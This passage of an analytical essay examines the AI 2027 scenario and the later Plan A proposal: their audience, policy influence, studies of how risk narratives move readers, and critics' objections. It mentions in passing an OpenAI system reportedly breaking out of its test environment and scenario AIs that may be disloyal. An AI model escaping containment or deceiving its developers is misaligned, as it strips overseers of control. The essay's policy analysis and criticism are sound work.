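This is a good argument for detail, but a weaker one for publishing a single scenario. Suppose a forecaster thinks ten paths are equally likely and that three end in disaster. A reader who sees only one path, whether it ends in disaster or happily, can't infer the forecaster's 30% probability of disaster from it, as they could from all ten. AI 2027 also contains fewer surprises than a typical randomly drawn path would, because its authors mostly wrote down what they thought most likely.

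Kokotajlo accepts much of this criticism. He hopes that more scenarios will show readers a range of possible futures and weaken the impression of certainty. Some readers took his team to be saying "This is what's going to happen", though he thought most did not. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the foreword saying that it doesn't know exactly when AGI will arrive.

### Whom the authors wanted to reach

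In the foreword, the authors say they hope the scenario will "spark a broad conversation" about where the world is heading and how to steer it. They add that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, for a narrower audience. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted governments and investors to recognise how soon AGI might arrive and what was at stake if the United States fell behind. The magazine compares the essay to the Long Telegram, the 1946 cable in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert Washington to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner wrote that perhaps a few hundred people could see what was coming, "most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs".

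Both authors start from a gap between insiders and everyone else, but they need different things from their readers. Kennan needed only a few officials to agree with him, and Aschenbrenner could also have succeeded without most voters hearing of him. A forecast meant to start a broad conversation needs a large audience, though it could succeed even if many readers rejected its predictions.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, published two scenarios in its AI Pathways project, neither as the preferred outcome. It wanted to "open up the meme space", meaning to get people to consider more than one or two AI futures.

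### How many people AI 2027 reached

Within a few weeks of AI 2027's publication, almost a million people had visited its website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to the AI Futures Project. Team members appeared on shows as different as the New York Times' technology podcast Hard Fork and the programme of the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. They also gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. On 15 May 2025 the Times published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a long conversation in which its columnist Ross Douthat asked Kokotajlo about subjects ranging from job losses to human extinction.

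A website visit can last a few seconds, so these figures are an upper limit on the number of people who read the scenario there. The best data on attention come from a video about AI 2027 made in 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address global problems. The nonprofit expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the video had 8.9 million by December. People had watched for 1.4 million hours in total, and the average view lasted about nine and a half minutes, or 29% of the video. The video cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched.

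The organisation's second film, about an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and got 2.7 million views. The makers think the subject was probably a major reason for the difference, though they aren't sure. A BBC World Service video on AI 2027 also did unusually well, and a story gives people a reason to keep watching. But the first film also had the advantage of novelty.

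They are even less sure what the views are worth. They guess that an hour of watching has between a third and a three-hundredth of the value of an hour reading their website, so the equivalent of one reading hour cost between 33 cents and $33. They have no good data on who watches or whether anyone behaves differently afterwards. When a commenter asked what the films were supposed to achieve, the team replied that it hadn't yet settled on a final measure. It wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but didn't know what to ask of them.

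### Vice President Vance

The scenario's most prominent reader is Vice President J.D. Vance. Douthat interviewed him too, and Catholic News Agency (2025) covered that interview on 21 May, six days after Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo appeared. Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest and looked forward to moral guidance on AI from Pope Leo.

Later accounts of this remark differ on whether Vance had read the report. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* says that he "claims to have read the report". tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian article that draws on the Washington Post, says he had read it and was seriously worried. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on the Guardian's reporting, says only that he appeared to refer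 to it. In his newsletter *AI #117*, under the heading "Write That Essay", the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the episode as encouragement to write, because someone like the vice president might read the result.

Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Some people in AI safety took this as proof that AI 2027 had failed, since Vance still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose a race. Others were delighted that a vice president would treat a pause as conceivable at all. They pointed out that Washington has viewed new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so the scenario could hardly have given him that idea. This defence is fair, but it also makes the remark poor evidence that the scenario influenced Vance in either direction. Douthat was the one who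 brought up a pause, and nobody knows what Vance would have answered if he had never read the scenario.

More than a year later, Vance was still uneasy about AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports his comments to a Christian podcaster about the mood at some AI companies, and contrasts them with his administration's support for deregulation and data centres. The article doesn't link his unease to AI 2027. If the scenario did contribute to it, the administration still supported deregulation.

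### From readers to decisions

Nobody has publicly traced a law, a government order or a company's decision to AI 2027. Good evidence would be a memo that cites the scenario as a reason, or an official who says they changed position after reading it. Even then, the same thing might have happened without it.

The team has had contact with people in government. Congressional aides commented on drafts, the team's blog invites people who work on AI policy to play the tabletop exercise, and the AI Futures Project offers to run it for groups that ask. But the team hasn't said how many officials have played or what they did afterward. A private briefing could have a large effect without the public knowing about it. Some people who share the team's fears think it should spend less time on long forecasts and more on private briefings. They may be right, although a famous scenario probably makes those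 briefings easier to get.

The authors never expected AI to become the public's main concern. In the scenario, only 4% of Americans name it as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, even though AIs can by then hack on their own. After publication, the authors defended this number by noting that only 1% had named climate change the month before. Many people worry about climate change but still name something else first. If worry about AI works the same way, a scenario could reach millions of people without giving politicians much reason to act.

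### Experiments on readers

Researchers have tested how accounts of AI risk affect people, but only with material much shorter than AI 2027. Much of the interest in these effects comes from the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to this complaint, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive.

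In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

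The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The p-values are corrected for multiple testing because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
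| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Worry about catastrophe rose by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Worry about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, and participants in every group thought such harms more likely than existential ones. The exception, in the last row, is that people in the second experiment who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. That result just missed significance after correction, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. The third experiment's uncorrected p-value implies a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

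Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read five headlines, which takes about a minute, and answered questions straight afterwards. Someone who spends two hours on AI 2027 might change their mind much more, or might have time to notice its flaws. The experiments also measured worry, and people can easily worry about two problems at once. A regulator's staff and a foundation's budget are harder to divide. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction, accepting Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but treating the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question.

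*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines one version of the institutional argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. But it concedes that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

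In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how an actual AI forecast affected readers' views. Field randomly gave 111 people with a background in machine learning one of four short readings, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and, as a baseline, a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not significantly, and Aschenbrenner's vivid account had about the same effect as the Wired article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so Field could have detected only a fairly large effect.

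A live event seemed to do more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of people at Harvard before and after an hour of talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven bands and it moved up by one. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

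Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject moved up and none moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. This fits with Field's finding that specialists barely moved, though ten people are too few to settle it. There was no control group or follow-up a month later, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. People may also have felt they ought to report more worry right after listening to an hour of reasons to worry.

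These studies measure how worried people are, but *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) looked at how many kinds of harm people could think of. In the control group, three categories (damage to health, loss of services and breaches of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. People who read a story gave more varied answers, and those who also discussed one gave the most varied. The entropy of the answers was 2.33, 2.93 and 3.70 in the three groups, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common categories out of a possible 17. So a story can broaden the range of harms people consider as well as draw their attention, at least when they talk about it afterwards. People who think of more harms may still misjudge which ones are likely.

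### The most frightening version

People find vivid dangers easier to discuss than dull ones. An academic quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in popular books about superintelligence but warned that an easily discussed risk isn't necessarily the greatest one.

The coverage of AI 2027 partly supports this worry. Humanity survives in one of the two endings, but the headline on Douthat's interview was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In China, Sina Finance and The Paper told readers in a headline that the doomsday timeline had arrived. When the team moved its forecast for fully autonomous programming to the early 2030s, Antena 3 reported in January 2026 that the end was coming later, although the new forecast contained no date for the end of humanity. By November, according to Patel, Kokotajlo again expected superintelligence in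 2027.

Selective coverage makes it harder to treat a published scenario as a sample of possible futures. Suppose ten careful people each write up a different one of ten equally likely paths, seven of which end well, and the press covers only the worst. The public hears about a disaster, even though nobody has exaggerated anything. Publishing more scenarios won't correct that impression if editors and recommendation algorithms keep picking the same kind.

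Kokotajlo replies that silence would be worse. He told Sun he would feel silly warning people that their bus was heading off a cliff while asking them not to mention it in case the driver accelerated. He worries that companies will use AI 2027 to raise money and justify haste, but thinks the public's best hope is to get them to slow down. He also blames optimists for the shortage of hopeful scenarios. He was disappointed by a blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the next few years without explaining how anyone would make AI safe or who would control it. As a result, he says, the slowdown ending of AI 2027 may be the most detailed positive vision of the AI future.

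This is a convincing reason to publish something, but a weaker reason to lead with one dramatic story, since a team could also inform people with several shorter scenarios and a probability for each kind of ending. That version would probably attract fewer readers, and nobody has tested whether those readers would be better informed.

Kokotajlo also has a longer-term reason for wanting attention. He expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and tportal quotes him as hoping that ideas like Plan A will already be part of the public debate by then. If he is right, a scenario could prove useful years after publication, even if it has led to no decisions so far. But a president in that position would need advice on what to do, and AI 2027 deliberately made no recommendations.

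## Testing and recommending policy

The AI 2027 team tried to supply that advice in its next large scenario. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the team promised a story about roughly what the American government should do as AI takes off, along with a playbook with arguments for each recommendation.

AI 2027 is wrong if events go differently from its forecast, but a recommendation can be good advice even if governments ignore it. Critics can examine the recommendation's conditional claim that certain results would follow if governments adopted it. The team could have made that claim in the playbook alone, but it also wrote a story because it thinks many AI policies stop making sense once someone tries to describe them in operation.

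### Scenario scrutiny

In scenario scrutiny, someone with a proposal writes a plausible story in which it works. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning nobody could do better for themselves by acting differently. If a company could profit by evading a rule but doesn't, the writer has to explain why or rewrite the passage.

The team lists six weaknesses in policy proposals that writing a scenario can expose. One is having no content beyond an appeal to popular values. Someone may call for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI without having decided who votes on what, and will notice the gap when the story reaches the first meeting. Another is relying on a bad analogy. Governments have offered retraining after earlier waves of automation, but it may not help this time if AI also automates the manual jobs that displaced office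 workers move into.

A popular goal can have consequences that nobody has thought through. Many American strategies amount to reaching AGI before China, and the writer Gwern asks what America would then do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China caught up. To continue a scenario past that point, its author has to decide what America does.

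Optimistic assumptions are harder to spot, especially the assumption that people won't follow their incentives. Countries that were racing towards AGI before they signed a treaty will probably look for ways around it. A plan can also contradict itself or fail to address the main problem. To illustrate this last failure, the team adds to AI 2027 a law, passed by Congress in 2026, that makes AI developers strictly liable for harm. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects OpenBrain's choice between continuing with an AI that may be disloyal and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind.

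Supporters of liability can reply that they are worried about people misusing AI while courts still work. The team accepts this reply, so the result of the test depends on which future the author expects. For a modest policy, the team suggests writing the default story first and then adding the policy. If the policy changes nothing, the author can look for a story in which it does matter, and ask how much they had to change events to get there.

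A reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim, so an insult on television could change American policy even though no country's interests had changed. The team allows for people who act against their interests, as long as the author gives the reason. But this weakens the test, because an author can invent a reason for almost any convenient decision.

Even a plausible success story doesn't show that a policy is good overall. The team compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client shouldn't award the contract just because the builder has a blueprint, but can reasonably refuse to consider a builder without one.

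### The missing verification technology

The best example of the method working comes from Plan A. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing this down, the team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that the other side was complying, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So earlier in the story they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

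The repair also changed what the authors recommend today. Scott Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that the technology would take one or two years to get ready, so work has to start before governments want a deal. He has recommended grants to organisations working on it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, say the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and the technology would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

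The authors could have found the verification problem without a story, since an arms-control negotiator would have asked about it at the start. But writing the story made them decide when the technology had to be ready, which turned a general concern into an urgent task.

### What the method costs

The team concedes four drawbacks. A story follows one path, so readers can't tell which parts the author is sure of or which parts the recommendation depends on, and critics may focus on details that don't matter. A story also takes a busy official longer to read than a list of principles. Its author may become more confident while still confused about the parts they glossed over. The author may also settle on policies that work only in the future they happened to write about, which the team considers perhaps the biggest risk.

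The team suggests footnotes and supplements, a short list of the main ideas, outside reviewers, and several scenarios with different starting points. Writing several scenarios takes by far the most work. Plan A alone took most of the team's time for a year, according to the AI Futures Project.

### What Plan A recommends

Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he and his co-authors were trying to solve five problems, in order of priority: losing control of AI, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with biological weapons. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over five options.

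| Option | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| Plan D | Races to superintelligence as fast as possible |
| Plan C | Slows down by a few months while keeping its lead over China |
| Plan B | Slows down and also holds China back, through strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| Plan A | Makes a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly |
| Plan S | Makes a deal with China to shut development down |

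Plan A combines four principles: buying time by preventing an intelligence explosion, making AI research completely transparent, spreading AI among more companies and countries, and keeping progress reversible.

The plan relies heavily on transparency. Companies would publish everything about their research except the finished weights, so that outsiders could "check the AI company's homework", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). Data centres that serve customers would keep conversations private, but slow connections between their chips would make training there extremely inefficient. Companies would train new models in separate centres, where inspectors from several countries would ensure that all activity became public. Rivals could then copy the leader's methods, which would spread power and remove much of the reward for racing.

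The plan needs a way back because the world keeps making chips during the slowdown. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. Suppose the last stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year when the deal began. It would take about five weeks if the deal collapsed after computing power had grown a hundredfold.

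The authors therefore want every new data centre to have a switch that lets either the American or the Chinese government destroy it, which they call mutually assured compute destruction. If the governments don't trust the switches, America could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

The authors also have reasons not to go too slowly. Arms-control agreements often collapse, and Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The authors estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so they want to finish before then.

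### What Plan A predicts

The authors also predict what would follow if America took their advice. They expect China to agree because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. In their forecast, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments eventually cap growth at one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Americans live on a citizens' dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

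The prediction about China may be the weakest. A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that China leads in areas such as batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI threatens its survival. Kokotajlo replied that the argument that China would want a deal is significantly weaker if China catches up or doesn't realise how dangerous a short gap could be. He added that America would then have more reason to want one. But the deal needs both governments to want it at the same time.

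Readers can also struggle to separate the predictions from the advice. In the story, people hand the most dangerous powers of government to AI in 2040, the year in the title, and an intelligence explosion begins soon afterwards. Alexander says this timing is "just for narrative flow" and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure it is safe.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve Plan A before publication, calls it an optimistic forecast. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Ngo's complaint that readers can't distinguish what the authors want from what they included for realism. For example, Ngo would prefer a slower handover to AI, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team says it wishes it had done better here. It wrote a supplement about its assumptions, but thinks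 the format makes some confusion unavoidable.

### Why the authors published it

The authors don't expect governments to follow their advice. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo's own estimate rose from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment in July 2026, while his estimate for Plan D fell from 30% to 20%. Even under Plan A, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Combining that figure with the authors' 5–20% range gives a 4–17% chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to "recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

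The justification Alexander remembers best is that Plan A should set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician wants to ban data centres or retrain workers, voters can ask where the policy leads and whether the result is as good as Plan A. If it isn't, they can demand something better. Alexander also shares Kokotajlo's hope of having a plan ready for a crisis, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis.

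A ready plan could be valuable even if it is unlikely to be used, but using Plan A as the floor for judging other policies is less fair than it sounds. Plan A predicts its own good result, and does so for a world in which America governs itself unusually well, while a politician's retraining programme has to get through the actual Congress. A fair comparison would assume the same government for both.

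Alexander exaggerates when he says that nobody else has a plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty, with commentary. It also lists the treaty's drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead in AI and the risk that inspections will expose sensitive information. Lawyers can amend a treaty clause by clause, unlike a story, but a treaty doesn't have to describe what the parties do each year after signing.

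A staff member at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had worked on Plan A for months. They said in the launch discussion that it wasn't the best plan they had seen, only the best one written up in such detail. The AI Futures Project told another reader that Plan S might be better than Plan A. A floor doesn't have to be the best plan, but critics who prefer a shutdown or a lighter approach will have to write a lot before anyone can compare their alternatives with Plan A in the same detail.

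### One plan in several futures

Scenario planners avoid relying on one story by testing the same policy in different imagined worlds. The Centre for Future Generations built five scenarios around two questions: whether AI that automates research leads quickly to fully autonomous, general-purpose agents or progress levels off into narrower tools, and whether one dominant actor controls development or many compete. The centre also considered other factors, and the five scenarios don't correspond one-to-one with the four possible combinations of answers. Each scenario states its assumptions and has two endings.

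In the centre's first scenario, The Plateau, AI models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026 because developers are running short of training data. American investment stalls, and Europe builds smaller, cheaper models on open-source work. The scenario has two endings, A Bright Winter and Decentralised Mayhem. The first explores whether slower, decentralised AI brings resilience and wide access.

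By August 2026, AI had begun solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics, so the opening of The Plateau has already proved wrong. This matters less than it would for AI 2027, because the centre never claimed that the scenario was the most likely one. Planners can still ask what would happen if progress stalled later. But if they don't revise their scenarios as these go out of date, they may prepare for worlds that can no longer happen.

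Governments also publish AI scenarios. Britain's Government Office for Science released *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) less than a month before Plan A came out. The office had developed an earlier set in 2023 but published it only in April 2025. The new document carries the notice "This is not a statement of policy", which probably makes it easier for officials to discuss futures that ministers would rather not endorse. The notice also means that readers can't treat the scenarios as recommendations.

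The Centre for Future Generations got feedback from an independent group of experts and talked informally with the AI 2027 team. The centre's set of worlds works well alongside a single detailed story. An author could write the story to find out how a plan might fail, then try the plan in each of the worlds.

Plan A would do badly in The Plateau. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the plan, says adopting anything so disruptive would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know whether superintelligence will arrive by then. He suggests agreeing now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown if enough of them appeared. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored many supposed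 red lines before. A government could still build verification technology in the meantime, because this costs relatively little and leaves the larger decision open.

### Whether the author can test the plan

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The team replied that a coherent scenario is very difficult to write. While working on Plan A, they often wrote up an idea they liked, found that it conflicted with another part of the plan, and had to choose between the two.

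Both sides have a point. Although a writer may struggle to make a long plan consistent, as the verification problem shows, the writer still chooses every move the opponents make. Consistency therefore rules out some bad plans, but not one that works only because the writer imagined Chinese leaders who react as hoped.

Kokotajlo hopes that people will go on to test plans with war games, in which somebody has the job of breaking the plan. Such games help only if the planners take the results seriously. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the Japanese navy ran war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one game, the player in charge of the Americans placed a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

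### Whether wise government does the work

Scenario scrutiny requires every actor to follow its incentives, but Plan A exempts the American government. This is partly unavoidable, because a scenario can only test advice by assuming that someone follows it. But Plan A needs America to sign a deal in 2029 and then keep making good decisions for another decade. Alexander's summary partly explains this by predicting that voters and politicians will come to trust AI forecasters, but the plan then depends on that prediction too.

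*Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on how governments would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want a ban but Chinese regulators don't, so the president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees. The critic argues that agreements normally exist to replace such contests with a procedure, and that governments won't let a rival destroy their data centres without one. The critic also can't tell whether the authors predict or merely hope that the governments would keep making wise decisions.

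Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He said he would gladly add a better procedure if someone proposed one. In his view, transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments muddled through everything else. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as an improvement, but it doesn't explain why a decade of muddling through would go as well as it does in the story.

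Dave Friedman makes a related objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, with America gaining China's ability to direct companies and China becoming as open to auditors as America. A commenter on the team's announcement wondered why no candidate in the story wins by promising to take over the AI companies, given how unpopular those companies are.

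Kokotajlo has conceded one political mistake, which is that almost nothing important happens in the story until America and China make their deal. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Writing the story did not help him notice this problem in time, even though the team had spent a year asking what happens next.

### Who is supposed to read it

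*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, describes Plan A as halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty. Charlie Bullock, who also liked Plan A, joked that he wanted to begin his next draft bill with a 25,000-word novella set in Victorian London. Some readers don't see who would want this mixture, since few politicians have time to read it and they will find much of it bizarre.

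AI 2027 is clearly aimed at policymakers in Washington. Alexander says the authors moved a discussion of how to auction galaxies out of the main text because it might put policymakers off. Kokotajlo says they wrote about a race with China because people in Washington already think in those terms. Defenders of the scenario format expect congressional aides to read such forecasts.

But the floor that Alexander describes is for voters, and the verification supplements are most useful to engineers. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, plans to assign the scenario to his law students and have them test their own ideas the same way. Mowshowitz expects that most people who encounter Plan A will never read it and will mainly remember that it recommends slowing AI down through a deal with China. They would miss the step-by-step reasoning that the scenario was written to provide.

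## The sceptical view: advocacy presented as prediction

The AI Futures Project labels Plan A a recommendation and AI 2027 a forecast. Some sceptics reject the second label. They think its authors picked the future that worried them most, added graphs and credentials, and left readers to assume that the world is heading there. On this view, AI 2027 is also advocacy, and it is harder to argue with than an open recommendation because it looks like research.

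*AI 2027* denies this in a footnote, mentioned in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*. The footnote says that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making a prediction come true, that the authors "emphatically are not doing this", and that they hope the events never happen. But the sceptics could be right even if the footnote is sincere.

### Huang and Dai on human choice

Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, posted a criticism of AI 2027 soon after it came out and later discussed it with Jessica Dai in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang thinks that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately makes good outcomes less likely. In her view, when authors stress their forecasting skill, the near future starts to look settled, especially to people who haven't thought much about AI. She wanted AI 2027 to show where people could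 still change the outcome.

Huang finds few such places in the story. The outcome depends on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6, so two unknown committee members decide between extinction and a golden age. Companies replace workers with AI almost as soon as it is good enough, though real managers hesitate and disagree. AI safety researchers hand their own work to copies of an AI, and Huang asks why the people most afraid of losing control would do that without better checks. The slowdown ending does include a treaty with China, but the good outcome is largely due to luck, technical effort and virtuous people winning power struggles. Huang contrasts this with climate policy, where the central problem is getting countries to act together.

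Dai, a friend of Jasmine Sun's who works in AI safety, found the scenario depressing and couldn't tell what its authors wanted anyone to do. Dai compared them to a climate scientist who writes *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about global warming, and stops there. Sun replied on jasmi.news that she was glad the novel existed, since plenty of other people write policy reports.

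Huang and Dai would have preferred a format more like a choose-your-own-adventure book, with many turning points and the consequences of each choice. They noted that players in a tabletop exercise see what their own decisions lead to, while readers of AI 2027 see only the finished story. By the end they had softened a little, and Dai allowed that a scenario at least shows a path, whereas a prediction market gives only a number.

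Kokotajlo answered Huang online. By her account, he said recommendations would come later and would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to having a few powerful people use their influence privately, because there are "no adults in the room". Huang asked why the team hadn't waited and released the forecast and recommendations together.

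The recommendations came 15 months later, in Plan A. Until then, the best-known story about the future of AI lacked its authors' advice, which makes Huang's question seem more reasonable than it did in 2025. But if the authors believed their dates, they had a good reason to publish the warning first, because waiting would have used up nearly half the time the scenario allowed before superintelligence.

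### How a choice of story comes to look like a finding

Sceptics begin with the choice of which future to describe. Huang noticed that the forces driving the plot are mostly the ones AI safety researchers already worried about. The authors can reply that they described the most likely path they could find, and that likelihood is a question of fact, but which path is most likely depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities.

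Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a fast intelligence explosion that would look much the same however it started. The other 70% goes to slower progress, split among ten different histories at 7% each. The explosion is the most likely single story, although slower progress is more than twice as likely overall. A forecaster who honestly set out to write the most likely story could therefore spend a year writing up the less likely kind of future. Something like this happened with AI 2027, whose story has AGI in 2027 although Lifland's median was 2031.

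So the decision to write one detailed story, and to pick it by this rule, is partly a judgement about what readers need to hear. A coherent plot also doesn't show that a forecast is right. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, which uses AI 2027 as its main example, points out that someone can always write another coherent story with a different ending.

The presentation also lends the forecast authority. Scott Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten introduces the team by its credentials and calls his co-authors some of the "most epistemically virtuous people" he knows, meaning roughly that they reason carefully and honestly. The website is full of charts, and Huang complained about one that shows a single line even though its authors said the uncertainty was very large. She asked why they would fix readers' attention on that line if the honest error bars would cover the whole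 plot.

Dai was also unimpressed by the forecasters' records, since anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this point more carefully. It warns that people who forecast current events well may not be good at predicting radically new ones decades away, and that some groups of forecasters are made up of people who were already interested in AI.

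The supplements did make AI 2027 look more scientific, but they also gave titotal the detail needed to criticise it. A team that only wanted to look rigorous would have done better to keep its code private. But most readers probably never open the supplements, so they get the impression of rigour without seeing the uncertainty.

Finally, readers treat the scenario they have read as the default outcome. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, gives the best anecdote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, which he wrote after Kokotajlo's forecast had moved to later dates. According to Marcus, the White House policy adviser Sriram Krishnan noticed the change and was angry because he thought the original forecast had been misleading. If so, Krishnan had mistaken the most likely single year for a much firmer prediction.

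The AI Futures Project postponed its forecast, but had moved back towards shorter timelines within three months of publishing its new model. Nobody has surveyed readers of AI 2027 to find out how many took it as the default, but Kokotajlo thinks most did not.

### Marcus's charge of fiction

In his first piece on AI 2027, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus mostly praised the authors' aim. He agreed that the world is unprepared for superhuman AI and that people should stop being passive about it. But he called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and, with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, tried to show where it relies on storytelling when it should rely on evidence.

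One of Marcus's examples is the series of AIs from Agent-1 to Agent-5, each far better than the last. He says the authors never explain how anyone builds them. In the scenario, Agent-2 gets smarter every day because data centres full of copies generate training data. Marcus objects that this works mainly where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody can check an invented account of a drone war between India and Pakistan in the same way. When the technical explanation lacks detail, he says, the scene moves to the president's briefing room. The language also shifts from neutral descriptions of software to descriptions of an AI with feelings and motives.

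The scenario does move to the briefing room, but that isn't necessarily a trick. A forecaster in 2025 couldn't be expected to know exactly how to build Agent-4, since anyone who knew that could have built it. People often extrapolate a trend without knowing which inventions will continue it, so the forecast should be judged on whether this trend was a good one to extrapolate.

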